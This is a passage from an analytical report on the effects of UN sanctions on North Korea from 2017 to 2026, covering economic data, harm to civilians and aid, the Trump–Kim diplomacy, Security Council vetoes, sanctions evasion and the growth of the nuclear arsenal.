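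The newer satellite instrument, VIIRS, showed light in the area falling by about 50%. The fall in the DMSP data was far smaller and imprecisely estimated. DMSP was designed to observe clouds for weather forecasts, and it blurs light into neighbouring areas and records many dim places as completely dark. *How effective are sanctions on North Korea?* (Gibson, Kim and Boe-Gibson, 2022), an earlier version of the study, attributes much of the error to these false zeroes. A town already recorded as dark can lose all of its remaining light without any change in the data.

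This is a particular problem when comparing Pyongyang with the rest of North Korea, because most of the rest is very dark. Lee could easily have missed losses in small inland towns, in which case the true gap grew by more than he estimated. Son and Cho combined DMSP and VIIRS data to cover 1992 to 2019, so part of the change they found could come from joining the two series. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using only VIIRS in their county study.

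Even with better satellites, light is an imperfect measure of North Korea's output because, as Haggard and colleagues point out, the country rations electricity and lights up monuments. The Bank of Korea also reports that coal-fired and other thermal power generation rose in 2018 and 2019. If power stations were burning coal that North Korea could no longer export, the coal ban may have helped keep some lights on.

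### The border closure of 2020

In 2020 North Korea's trade fell by another 73%, to $860 million. Imports of textile materials fell by 91% and imports of plastic and rubber by 82%, although the Council had banned neither. The Bank of Korea estimates that output in transport and communications fell by 59%. The border closure explains these losses much better than UN sanctions, which had not changed since 2017.

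But the closure also hid what the sanctions would have done next. North Korea had been running record deficits, and the deadline for sending overseas workers home passed about a month before the border closed. If the country was paying for imports from savings, it would eventually have had to cut them. Kim and colleagues estimate that eliminating the deficit would have increased the loss in manufacturing output from 12.9% to 22%. The deficit shrank from $2.7 billion to $0.7 billion in 2020 because North Korea had stopped most trade, so there is no way to tell whether the country was about to run out of money.

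Light data do not solve the problem. 38 North's *A New Look at North Korea’s Economic Redistribution During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that light fell by an average of 36.8% between January 2018 and January 2020, then rose during the first two years of the pandemic, by 56.7% in Pyongyang. The economy is unlikely to have boomed while trade collapsed. 38 North suggests that a recovery from the earlier slump or new power stations could explain the increase.

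The earlier fall is also hard to attribute to sanctions. Light fell by 55.6% in farming districts, compared with 28.8% in mining districts and 23.5% in manufacturing ones, but bans on minerals and manufactured goods should have affected mining and manufacturing districts most. Changes in the electricity supply seem a more likely cause.

In January 2021, Kim Jong Un admitted that his economic plan had failed and partly blamed external factors. Kim and colleagues take these factors to mean sanctions, but by then North Korea had also kept its border closed for a year. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Economy Grows for the First Time in 4 Years* (2024) reports the Bank of Korea's estimate that the economy shrank for three years, then grew by 3.1% in 2023 as COVID controls eased and trade with China recovered. The UN's trade bans were still formally in force during this recovery, so the border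 closure had probably caused much of the slump after 2019.

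## Effects on food, health and aid from 2017

The Security Council never banned sales of food or medicine to North Korea, and it repeated in each resolution that it did not mean to harm civilians. But the 2017 resolutions restricted fuel, machinery and anything made of metal, including the diesel and pump parts that farms need and the needles that clinics need. Aid agencies also need banks, which mostly withdrew on their own.

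### How the bans reached civilians

North Korea has no oil or natural gas of its own, so its farmers need imported fuel for tractors, irrigation pumps, threshing machines and the trucks that carry seed and crops. Féron, Eriksson Fortier and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea*, quote a 2019 assessment by two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). The assessment found that farms short of fuel and spare parts used human and animal labor instead of machines. The work took longer, so they planted less land and lost more of the crop after harvest. Fuel shortages also kept patients from reaching county hospitals.

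The Panel of Experts listed goods needed for aid work that fell under the December 2017 ban on machinery, vehicles and metals, including irrigation equipment, ambulances, X-ray machines, syringes, catheters and well-drilling machinery. Officials applied the ban to anything with a metal part, down to screws and staples.

The effects of lost jobs are harder to trace because nobody outside the country has wage records showing how much households lost. Most garment workers were women, and seafood exports had grown from $21.6 million in 2009 to $190 million in 2016, so both bans affected industries that supported many households. Féron and colleagues also argue that economic stress exposes women to more domestic violence and trafficking, but they base this on patterns in other sanctioned countries.

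In September 2017, before the Council passed its broadest resolution, UN agencies lost the channel they used to send money to Pyongyang. Banks refused to handle payments for aid because they feared US penalties, even though the UN had not banned such payments. The Finnish charity Fida ended its work in the country in 2019, saying that financial sanctions had made it impossible.

### How an aid group obtained an exemption

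Under resolution 2397, the 1718 Committee could exempt any activity case by case if aid work required it. The UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018), which the Committee has updated several times, sets out the procedure. An aid group wrote a letter describing the project, the people it would help and how it had chosen them. The letter listed every item with its quantity and, where possible, make and model. It also gave the shipping dates, ports, payments and North Korean partners, and explained how the group would prevent diversion.

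The group's own government normally submitted the letter. If it could not, the UN's resident coordinator in Pyongyang could pass the letter on, and the Committee's secretary was the last resort. Any Committee member could block the request. Approval did not override national law, so a group might still need export licences from each country its goods came from.

In 2018 approval took 99 days on average, and the slowest case took more than five months, according to 38 North's *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (2019). The average fell to 15 days in 2019. The Committee had issued its first written guidelines in August 2018, on a US proposal, NK News reported. These guidelines probably helped reduce the delays. The averages exclude groups that gave up or never applied.

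The early exemption rules also suited aid work badly. An exemption lasted six months, but fundraising, buying, testing and delivery usually took nine to twelve months, according to Féron and colleagues. The Committee also wanted the goods sent in one consolidated shipment, and a change of supplier or route could invalidate the approval. By November 2020, the UN Security Council guidelines allowed nine months and three shipments. Experienced groups and those responding to emergencies could apply directly to the Committee.

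In June 2023 the Committee added an exception that the Council had created in 2022 for all its sanctions regimes. Under it, many aid groups no longer needed approval for payments or supplies that might otherwise breach an asset freeze. They still needed approval for syringes and pumps, because the exception did not cover the sectoral bans. The Committee also said, as it had in 2020, that it was working to create a banking channel.

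By 1 April 2024 the Security Council's sanctions committee had approved 101 requests, or about 16 a year, according to the UN Security Council's *Humanitarian Exemption Requests*. A larger gap was that only aid groups could use the procedure, which left out North Korea's own hospitals and farms. Féron and colleagues give the example of a cooperative farm that wants Chinese equipment for a water project but has no apparent way to apply for an exemption. UN agencies raised only $27.2 million for North Korea in 2018, about 1% of what the country spent on imports that year, so even a perfect exemption system for aid would have left most civilian purchases under the ban.

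### The rehabilitation centre in Pyongyang

Ignis Community, a small aid organisation, built a centre in Pyongyang for children with cerebral palsy and autism. It could treat 450 outpatients a day and house 40 inpatients. Before then, doctors there had no official specialism in either condition. The building was complete by October 2019, but the medical equipment contained metal, so Ignis needed an exemption to ship it.

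Féron and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Ignis, say sanctions had delayed the centre's opening since 2016. The metal ban cannot explain the early delay, because the Council adopted it only in December 2017. Ignis's bank had asked it to close its accounts in February 2017, and transport companies on the border did not want to carry its cargo. The Committee's list shows an exemption for the centre's equipment dated 12 August 2022, although Ignis may have had an earlier one. By then North Korea's own border closure was also an obstacle.

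### The estimate of 3,968 deaths

Féron and colleagues estimate that delays and funding gaps in four UN aid programmes may have caused 3,968 deaths in 2018, including 3,193 among children under five. Korea Peace Now, a campaign for a peace agreement on the peninsula, commissioned their report. The figures come from the 38 North study led by the surgeon Kee Park, who also co-wrote the report.

| Programme | People not reached | Estimated deaths | Deaths attributed to delays |
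|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of severe child malnutrition | 5,000 | 1,650 | 223 |
| Vitamin A for children | 83,565 | 343 | 46 |
| Water and sanitation | 91,891 | 703 | 95 |
| Emergency kits for childbirth | 337,750 | 1,272 | 172 |
| Total | 518,206 | 3,968 | 535 |

The last column is off by one because of rounding. Nobody counted these deaths. The researchers took the number of people each programme had planned to reach, subtracted those it did reach, and applied published estimates of how many lives such programmes save:

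deaths = people not reached × death rate without the programme × share of deaths it prevents

For mothers, the study assumes that the kits prevent 32.2% of deaths. The result of 72 deaths implies a death rate of about 66 per 100,000 births:

337,750 × 0.00066 × 0.322 = 72

To estimate the part due to delays, they assumed that every programme ran at half capacity during the average 99-day wait:

3,968 × (99 ÷ 365) × 0.5 = 538

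The published figure is 535. So the split between delays and funding rests on an assumption about capacity. It would change if a programme had enough stock to keep working during a delay, or had to stop completely.

The study attributes the other 87% of the deaths to a funding shortfall. The UN asked donors for $111 million in 2018 and received less than a quarter of it. Sanctions may have put some donors off, but Féron and colleagues also mention donor fatigue and crises elsewhere, so it would be wrong to attribute all 3,968 deaths to UN sanctions.

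Some of the inputs are doubtful. The childbirth figures assume that the programme would have worked as if every targeted woman had received a kit. Féron and colleagues describe North Korea's care during pregnancy and delivery as excellent, which makes a one-third cut in deaths less likely. For water and sanitation, 38 North gives 265,000 people not reached, while the later report gives 91,891. These add up to exactly 356,891, the number the programme had targeted, so one publication has probably confused the people reached with the people missed. Yet both report 703 deaths. Depending on which figure the researchers used, the correct number could be about 240 or about 2,000.

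38 North calls its total a minimum because it leaves out private charities and most other aid. Those omissions would make the total too low, but errors in the figures for the included programmes could still make it too high. 38 North writes that the number should "reframe the thinking about sanctions" and is not a definitive count. The method does not support the "reasonable certainty" that Féron and colleagues claim.

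### Smith's three tests

Hazel Smith, who worked in North Korea from 1998 to 2001, examined the ethics of the sanctions more broadly in a 2020 article, *The Ethics of United Nations Sanctions on North Korea*. Smith accepts that disarming North Korea is a just cause and uses criteria adapted from the ethics of war to assess whether the sanctions were also just.

Smith questions the sanctions' effectiveness, necessity and proportionality. She argues that they were never likely to make North Korea give up its weapons. She looked in Seoul, Washington and Britain for an official plan showing how economic pressure would lead to disarmament, or a study of the likely harm to civilians, and found neither. She thinks the Council strained the requirement of necessity because governments had not tried sustained diplomacy, though she is willing to leave this question undecided. On proportionality, she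 argues that the sanctions endangered the food supply of millions of people who had no say in the weapons program.

Her main evidence concerns fuel. In a 2020 commentary for Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, she argued that earlier measures had already banned military fuels, so the 2017 fuel limits fell mostly on civilians. Farm output collapsed in 2018, and she estimated that the country could no longer feed about a third of its people.

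Smith (2021), in *North Korea Sanctions and the Fungibility Problem*, also rejects the argument that any import helps the army, pointing out that diesel cannot replace rocket fuel and coal cannot run a tractor. But by her own figures, the armed forces used about 31% of refined fuel in 2010. About a third of that went into trucks that also carried civilian goods, which leaves about a fifth of the country's refined fuel for other military uses. The Council therefore had a military reason to limit ordinary fuel. But when the army has first claim on diesel, those limits can leave farms short of fuel.

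Smith compares the sanctions to acts that the Geneva Conventions forbid in war, citing a 1977 protocol against destroying crops and irrigation works. The legal comparison is weak because the protocol covers attacks made "for the specific purpose" of denying people food, and the Council allowed food imports. The moral comparison is stronger, because a government can be responsible for harm it foresaw but did not intend.

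Her argument depends largely on the first test, because if sanctions achieve nothing, almost any harm to civilians is disproportionate. Someone who thinks the sanctions slowed the weapons program, even without ending it, could weigh that benefit against the harm and reach a different conclusion from the same harvest figures.

### The replies

In Kelly and Smith's *Response to PacNet #24* (2020), James Kelly, a former US assistant secretary of state who had negotiated with North Korea, replied to Smith that the Council had acted after years of sanctions on the elite had achieved little. He argued that North Korea's leaders were making food shortages more likely by their own choices. He said they had closed the border while thousands of tons of cargo reportedly sat in Chinese depots, ignored or refused offers from Western charities, and rebuffed South Korea. He thought markets and private plots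 made another famine on the scale of the 1990s unlikely.

Smith replied that markets distribute food but do not grow it. Gardens and hillside plots had produced about 300,000 tons in 2016–17, while the large farms had produced about 5 million. She agreed that the government was mainly responsible, but denied that this excused outsiders who made matters worse.

The United States, Japan and European governments blamed Kim Jong Un for spending money on weapons instead of food, as Dawn (2019) reported. The cost of grain gives this argument some support. The WFP put the food deficit for 2018–19 at 1.36 million tons, according to Canadian Cattlemen. Covering it would have cost about $435 million, based on the value Smith cites of $320 million for a million tons of rice and maize. North Korea imported nearly $3 billion of goods in 2019 and could have bought the grain if its leaders had made food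 the priority, though the export bans had taken away most of the legal income it would have used.

The shortages also began long before the sanctions. The country's oil consumption had already fallen by four-fifths, from 3.8 million tons in 1991 to 0.75 million in 2017, before the tightest limits began. Famine killed hundreds of thousands of people in the 1990s, when no UN sanctions were in place.

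### What the food figures can separate

According to UN figures, the 2018 harvest was 4.95 million tons, 9% below 2017 and 16% below 2016. That implies about 5.9 million tons in 2016 and 5.4 million in 2017. Nearly half of the two-year fall had therefore happened by the 2017 harvest, and the Council's first limit on ordinary fuel took effect only that October. The pattern was similar in South Hwanghae, the main grain province, where output fell by 30% over the two years and by 19% in the second, according to Pacific Forum (2019). That implies a drop of about 14% in the first year.

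The oil limits could have caused some of the second fall, but the weather was also bad. WFP (2019) blamed dry spells, heatwaves and floods first, and then shortages of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. The effects of the weather and the shortages are hard to separate because farmers need diesel most when the rain fails.

A drought in 2015 shows how energy shortages can reduce harvests. *Energy shortages undermine agricultural drought resistance* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used satellite measurements of the faint glow that plants give off during photosynthesis. In July 2015 this glow fell by 22.9% in North Korea's rice areas and by 5.6% in South Korea's, although the drought was more severe in South Korea. That year's rice yields fell by 16.4% in the North and rose by 4.4% in the South. North Korea had irrigation equipment on a larger share of its cropland, but often lacked the power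 to run it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the energy shortage to sanctions, along with decaying power lines and the government's own choices. Their statistical model uses yearly data from 1995 to 2020, which gives too few observations to isolate the effect of the 2017 limits. The drought came before those limits, so it shows that farms were already vulnerable and makes it more believable that a further cut in fuel would hurt them. Comparing 2018 with 2015, allowing for rainfall, would better test how much the limits hurt farms.

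Even less is known about what people ate. The UN estimated in 2019 that 10.1 million people, about 40% of the population, were short of food. According to UNICEF, the state had cut daily rations to 300 grams, from 380 a year earlier. In March 2019 Smith expected deaths on a large scale that year without substantial aid. China and Russia sent food. Smith later acknowledged that the disaster had not happened and that there was too little data to show how the oil limits had affected people's health.

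Stunting, or low height for age, is the best measure of long-term child nutrition. It fell from 28% of children in 2012 to 19% in 2017. UN sanctions were still targeted for most of that period, and the 2017 survey was done just as broad sanctions began. UN agencies seem not to have repeated the survey before the border closed in 2020. The closure also ended their food assessments inside the country.

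Later figures rely on models and remote observation. Zhang and colleagues put undernourishment at about 41%, close to the UN's 2019 estimate of the share of people short of food. They also report that the rate had often been near 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in stunting and suggests that the models don't measure small changes reliably.

In *The return of famine to North Korea*, Smith (2023) estimates that the 2021 harvest could feed only 20 million of the country's 25.9 million people, and faults the government's policies as well as the sanctions. Imports had covered such gaps before. Selling rice and maize to North Korea was legal in 2021, but China recorded no sales of either because the border was still closed.

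## Political results and weakening enforcement, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 North Korea showed more restraint than ten years of targeted sanctions had ever produced. It tested no nuclear device and no intercontinental missile that year. On 1 January Kim Jong Un offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. In March Donald Trump accepted an invitation to meet him, and in April Kim announced an end to nuclear and long-range missile tests. In May North Korean engineers blew up tunnels at their nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists.

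Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Kim signed a commitment to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, but the text had no detailed timetable and no means of verification, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Touted a 'Very Special Relationship' With Kim Jong Un*. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, but the Security Council left its sanctions unchanged.

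### What North Korea asked for in Hanoi

The second summit, in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019, ended early without an agreement. Trump told reporters that North Korea had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety". Hours later the North Korean foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said the North had asked for relief from only five of eleven UN resolutions, all from 2016 and 2017, and only from the parts that hurt the civilian economy. In return, he said, North Korea would permanently dismantle its plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, with American experts present.

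These accounts differ less than they seem to. Ri almost certainly meant the five broad resolutions, since the Council's only other one in those years just added names to the sanctions list. The five were less than half of the resolutions, but they contained every sectoral ban, and by the end of 2017 those bans covered about 97% of North Korea's exports. Lifting them, as Kim asked, would have removed nearly all of the economic pressure and left roughly the sanctions of 2015.

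His offer was also large but partial. It left out North Korea's existing warheads and missiles, and American officials believed that the country enriched uranium at other sites too. The exchange would have been hard to undo, because China or Russia could have vetoed a resolution restoring the bans. Choe Son Hui, then a vice foreign minister, claimed two weeks later that Trump had been open to relief if the sanctions could return automatically, but that his advisers had stopped him. Her account needs some caution, because North Korea had an interest in dividing Trump from his advisers.

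Trump and Kim met briefly at the inter-Korean border in June 2019, and lower-level talks in Stockholm failed that October. At the end of the year, Kim said he no longer felt bound by the testing pause. He resumed launching intercontinental missiles in 2022.

### Sanctions or completed tests

One explanation for the talks is that the sanctions worked. North Korea stopped testing soon after the Council passed its broadest measures, and in Hanoi it sought relief from those measures. Kim gave a different explanation. After the November 2017 launch he declared the country's nuclear force complete, and in April 2018 he said that further tests were therefore unnecessary.

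The timing slightly favours Kim's version. He made his New Year offer only ten days after resolution 2397, and Chinese buyers could still take delivery of North Korean clothes until December. But coal income had been falling since February 2017, and Kim could foresee further losses before they appeared in the customs figures.

But the claim that the work was finished was premature. By 2018 North Korea had flown its largest missile only once, and it tested several more intercontinental missiles from 2022. If its engineers still had things to learn in 2018, the pause in testing held the program back, and Kim must have wanted something in exchange, perhaps sanctions relief, a meeting with an American president, or a lower risk of war after a year of American threats.

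The missile tests probably explain much of why Kim began negotiating when he did, and the sanctions explain much of what he asked for in the talks. If so, the pressure helped bring about a pause of more than four years in intercontinental missile launches, and helped give Washington a bargaining chip that it never managed to trade.

It is harder to argue that a little more pressure would have led to disarmament. The sanctions stayed in place after Hanoi, but North Korea did not publicly make a better offer. In 2020 its government closed the border to keep out COVID-19, and its trade fell by 73%, compared with about 49% in 2018, the first full year of the broad bans. The closure shows how much economic loss the leadership was willing to accept, although a temporary measure against a disease is a different decision from giving up nuclear weapons.

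### Proposals to ease the sanctions

China and Russia circulated a draft resolution on 16 December 2019 that would have lifted the bans on seafood, textiles and statues. It would also have exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas from sanctions and cancelled the order to send overseas workers home, which had a deadline six days later.

The first draft from China and Russia kept the mineral bans and sought relief for industries that employed many ordinary North Koreans. The United States had estimated in 2017 that textiles, seafood and overseas labour earned North Korea about $1.6 billion a year. It said it was too early for relief while North Korea was threatening new tests and refusing to talk. China and Russia tried again in 2021 with a version that would also have removed the cap on refined petroleum. They never put either draft to a vote.

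UN sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, and the United States could veto their repeal. China and Russia could therefore only enforce the bans less strictly and block new ones.

### The workers who stayed

The order to send workers home reduced their numbers at first. Russia reported that the number of North Koreans with valid work permits fell from 30,023 to 11,490 during 2018. China said it had sent back more than half of its North Korean workers that year but gave no total. The remaining workers were due to leave by 22 December 2019, but a month later North Korea shut its border, so many of them could not go home.

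That excuse no longer held once North Korea began letting its citizens return in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, 10,000 to 20,000 workers went home from China, but about 10,000 new ones arrived there between January 2025 and January 2026. These figures come from *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that took over much of the UN Panel's work. The MSMT estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans now work in at least 17 countries, with 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia.

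Many North Korean workers enter Russia as students. Study visas made up more than 98% of the visas Russia issued to North Koreans in 2025, and Russia changed its law to let their holders earn money, as 유 reports in *북한, 불법 해외 노동자 파견으로 지난해 최대 8억 달러 수익*, a Korean-language summary of the team's findings. Resolution 2397 still covers these workers because it applies to any North Korean earning income abroad, whatever the visa. Some of them build military drones in factories at Alabuga, in Tatarstan.

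MSMT estimates that the North Korean government earned $450 million to $800 million from overseas labour in 2025. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with some of the team's other numbers. MSMT says workers in Russia earn about $7,500 a year on average, so 30,000 of them would earn $225 million. To reach $800 million, the workers elsewhere, who number at most about 71,000, would have to earn $575 million, or at least about $8,100 each. Yet the team says wages in Russia can be up to five times those in China. Computer programmers could make up the difference, since some earn up to $10,000 a month. Unless there are many of them, the true total is probably nearer the bottom of the range.

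Even $450 million is close to the $500 million that the United States estimated in 2017. According to NK News, the UN Panel of Experts had also reported $500 million a year from about 100,000 workers in 2023, though its information came from a single government. The ranges are too wide to show whether there are now fewer workers than before the order, but the income seems to have recovered.

### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

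In resolution 2397, the Security Council had promised further oil cuts if North Korea launched an intercontinental missile, which it did on 24 March 2022. The United States proposed lowering both oil limits by a quarter, from 4 million to 3 million barrels a year for crude and from 500,000 to 375,000 for refined products. These cuts were much milder than those of 2017. China and Russia vetoed the draft resolution on 26 May, the first time either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea. China's ambassador argued that more sanctions would not solve the problem and blamed the United States for giving North Korea nothing in return for its restraint in 2018.

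The Council had been moving towards this split since the relief proposal of 2019. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had few reasons left to cooperate with Washington, and it soon had a use for North Korean shells. American officials said in September 2022 that Russia was buying them. In 2024 UN investigators reported that debris found in Kharkiv, Ukraine, came from a North Korean missile. Any purchase of North Korean arms violated an embargo that Russia had voted for.

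On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the Panel of Experts. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The Russian ambassador said the Panel had lost its objectivity and recycled Western material. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire each year unless the Council voted to renew them. The United States and others refused, because this would have let Russia veto the renewal of every measure adopted since 2006. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022), South Korea, the United States and Ukraine said Russia was trying to avoid scrutiny of its arms trade.

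Both motives are believable and compatible. Russia accepted open criticism from most of the Council to get rid of a body that only wrote reports, which suggests that the reports mattered more than their legal weight would imply. The Panel closed on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions and the 1718 Committee remained.

### Monitoring from outside the UN

Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. By late 2026 the team had published three reports, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, cybercrime, and overseas labour.

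MSMT uses its members' intelligence and public sources. Before publishing the labour report, it warned 35 countries and offered them a chance to respond, much as the Panel used to do. It can publish without Chinese or Russian consent. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) credits the team with identifying the state, party and military bodies that run the programmers and naming their front companies, information that was previously scattered.

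However, all eleven MSMT members support the sanctions, and readers cannot check the intelligence behind its findings. The Panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, so Beijing found it harder to dismiss the findings in its reports. North Korea rejects the MSMT as a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). The members seem to regard the team as second best to the Panel, because in September 2026 they asked the Council to restore the Panel at its former strength (Mr. Sanctions, *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers*, 2026).

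MSMT's reports lead to penalties, but narrow ones. In October 2026 the European Union listed three people and four organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*. Australia listed two people and two organisations, and the United States listed ten people and one organisation. The South Korean newspaper article *한·미 등 11개국·EU, 北 비핵화·대북제재 이행 촉구*, from Segye Ilbo, reports that the governments said they had drawn on MSMT's investigations. With the Security Council deadlocked, they have returned to the kind of targeted sanctions used before 2016.

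### Coal, fuel and ships in 2025

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025 and that its imports of refined oil from China and Russia were more than seven times the UN cap. An opposition lawmaker, Yu Yong-weon, released both figures, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). He did not explain how the agency reached them. Yu was criticising the South Korean government for imposing no new sanctions, so he had a reason to choose alarming figures, though they may still be accurate.

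If the estimates are roughly right, the coal ban has held up much better than the fuel cap. The estimated 1.5 million tons of coal exports is 7% of the 22.5 million tons that China alone bought in 2016. Estimated fuel imports are seven times the cap, or 3.5 million barrels, which is 78% of the 4.5 million that the United States thought North Korea imported before the cap. Coal exports are harder to keep up because coal is bulky and a foreign port has to accept it, whereas fuel imports require only a supplier that does not report them. The two main fuel suppliers, China and Russia, also hold vetoes on the Security Council.

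The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR), a campaign group in Seoul, thinks the coal estimate is far too low. With Data Desk, a British research group, it counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five major North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). More than 3,000 of the 2025 total were at Nampo, the main coal port. Ship-tracking data also showed that sanctioned vessels made as many as 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019.

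The increase is large enough to suggest that a lot more cargo is moving, but it is not a direct measure of coal shipments, because the count includes every kind of large cargo ship. A ship that waits at anchor for a week can also appear in several images, and more frequent photography would raise the count even if traffic stayed the same.

NKHR also argues that 1.5 million tons would fill fewer than 40 bulk carriers of 39,000 tons each, which seems very few compared with thousands of sightings. But smaller ships would need more trips. At 5,000 tons a voyage, an illustrative but ordinary load for a small coastal freighter, the same coal would take 300 trips. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that the NIS figure is a minimum, although NKHR may well be right that it is.

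Some coal may be leaving North Korea under the exemption for Russian coal shipped through Rajin, in the Rason zone. The exemption had caused little trouble in 2016. Sokolin reports in *North Korean illicit coal exports rising due to lax sanctions monitoring* that one bulk carrier, the Jianxin Phoenix, visited Rason at least seven times between May and August 2024 and delivered about 273,000 tons to Chinese ports. Satellite images suggest that this ship or similar ones had loaded at least 20 times by June 2026.

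The carrier repeatedly switched off its location signal before reaching Rason, which was unnecessary if the cargo was legal under UN rules. NKHR suspects that sellers mix North Korean coal into the Russian stockpile. The crew could also have been hiding Russian coal from American sanctions on Russia. An inspector at the port might have determined where the coal came from, but the exemption never required one, and the Panel that could have investigated no longer exists.

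Drawing on interviews with 22 former prisoners, escapees and former officials, NKHR concludes that North Korea's defence ministry has a near-monopoly on coal exports, and that the 2017 sanctions strengthened the ministry because no other institution could organise large illegal shipments. The ministry had already taken over important coal companies after Kim had his uncle executed in 2013, so the sanctions did not create its position. But their effect resembles what John Park and Jim Walsh described in procurement, where higher risk attracted more capable middlemen.

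### Crypto theft and arms sales

Cryptocurrency theft is now North Korea's largest known source of illegal income. MSMT's cyber report of October 2025 found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion from January to September that year, after $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. One theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounted for $1.4 billion of the 2025 total. Investigators can follow stolen coins on public ledgers, so the amounts are better measured than almost anything else about North Korea's finances. Identifying the thieves is harder, and they lose some of the value when they convert the coins into spendable money.

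The table compares these sums with what the same activities earned before the broad bans. The low end of the 2025 coal range values the NIS tonnage at the average 2016 price of about $53 a ton, and the high end uses the December 2016 price of about $92.

| Source of income | Before the broad bans, per year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | $1.2 billion (2016) | $80–140 million |
| Workers abroad | $500 million (US estimate, 2017) | $450–800 million (MSMT) |
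| Cryptocurrency theft | very little | at least $1.65 billion, January to September |
| Total | about $1.7 billion | about $2.2–2.6 billion |

The 2025 total is higher, even though it leaves out arms sales. It would be much lower in a year without a theft like Bybit, and it does not replace the lost revenue from textiles and minerals other than coal. But it undermines the revenue argument for the export bans. The Council took away most of the coal money, and within eight years hackers had stolen more in nine months than coal had earned in 2016, through thefts that no trade ban could have stopped.

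Nobody has published a reliable figure for the arms sales. The NIS says that between September 2023 and April 2026 North Korea sent Russia large quantities of artillery shells and hundreds of short-range ballistic missiles in exchange for drone and missile technology. Some of the payment may therefore not be in money. North Korea has also sent about 14,000 to 15,000 troops since 2024, according to Ukrainian and South Korean estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Trump says he might meet with North Korea’s Kim Jong Un*.

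Zhang and Ito (2025), in *Illuminating Dark Deals*, looked for the effect of the arms trade in night-time light. They picked 25 districts with many heavy-industry companies, using the same newspaper database as the earlier county study, and compared them with the rest of the country from January 2022 to December 2024. After September 2022 the industrial districts became 5.9% brighter relative to the others. Multiplying by the two conversion rates used in earlier studies gives the gain in local GDP:

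5.9 × 0.3 = 1.8% and 5.9 × 0.419 = 2.5%

The difference is statistically solid, but the evidence linking it to arms is weaker. American officials first spoke of Russian purchases in September 2022, while the NIS dates the large deliveries from a year later. Zhang and Ito found no clear jump around September 2023, but they did find one in late 2024. North Korea was also emerging from its COVID lockdown in the autumn of 2022, and rail freight with China resumed that September, which would have helped industrial cities too. Some of the gain is probably from arms, but it is impossible to tell from the study how much.

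### The growth of the arsenal

North Korea had an estimated 20 to 30 nuclear warheads when Kim last met Trump in 2019. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it had about 60 in January 2026, up from 50 a year before (The Korea Herald, *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*). The institute thinks the country has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 30 more. Outsiders cannot count the warheads, so they estimate how much material North Korea has made and how much each weapon uses. A higher figure can reflect new information as well as new weapons, but there is little doubt that the arsenal is growing.

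The arsenal therefore at least doubled in seven years under the broadest sanctions the Council had imposed on any country since the 1990s. Sanctions may still have had an effect, because North Korea might have built more with $3 billion a year in legal exports. They were unlikely to slow warhead production much, since the country mines and enriches its own uranium and needs little foreign money once the plants exist. They had a better chance of slowing the missile program, which uses imported parts, but North Korea has flown solid-fuel intercontinental missiles since 2023 and is now receiving Russian help.

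In late November 2026, Kim toured two factories that produce nuclear material, one new and one being expanded, and called for more weapons, according to WPXI's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*.

### Approaches to Kim in 2025 and 2026

That tour came a week after another failed attempt at a summit. In 2025 Trump had tried to reach Kim by telephone and then sent a letter, which a North Korean diplomat returned unopened. In August 2026 the United States and South Korea scaled back their main summer exercise. *Trump wants another Kim summit, but 3 hurdles stand in way* (Bahk, 2026) describes this step as conciliatory. North Korea fired about ten short-range missiles that month.

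Before Trump's trip to China in November, his officials discussed formally ending the Korean War, opening liaison offices, and issuing a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it dismantle its program. In return, they wanted limits on nuclear and missile tests. Kim set conditions that Washington would not accept, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Antena 3's *Întâlnirea care n-a mai avut loc*, and he and Trump did not meet.

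At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon in exchange for sanctions relief, and Trump thought the offer was too little. In 2026, American officials were considering a deal that would leave the whole arsenal in place. Kim could wait, because he had Russian support, stolen money and most of the fuel he needed, which made sanctions relief worth less to him than it had been in 2019.

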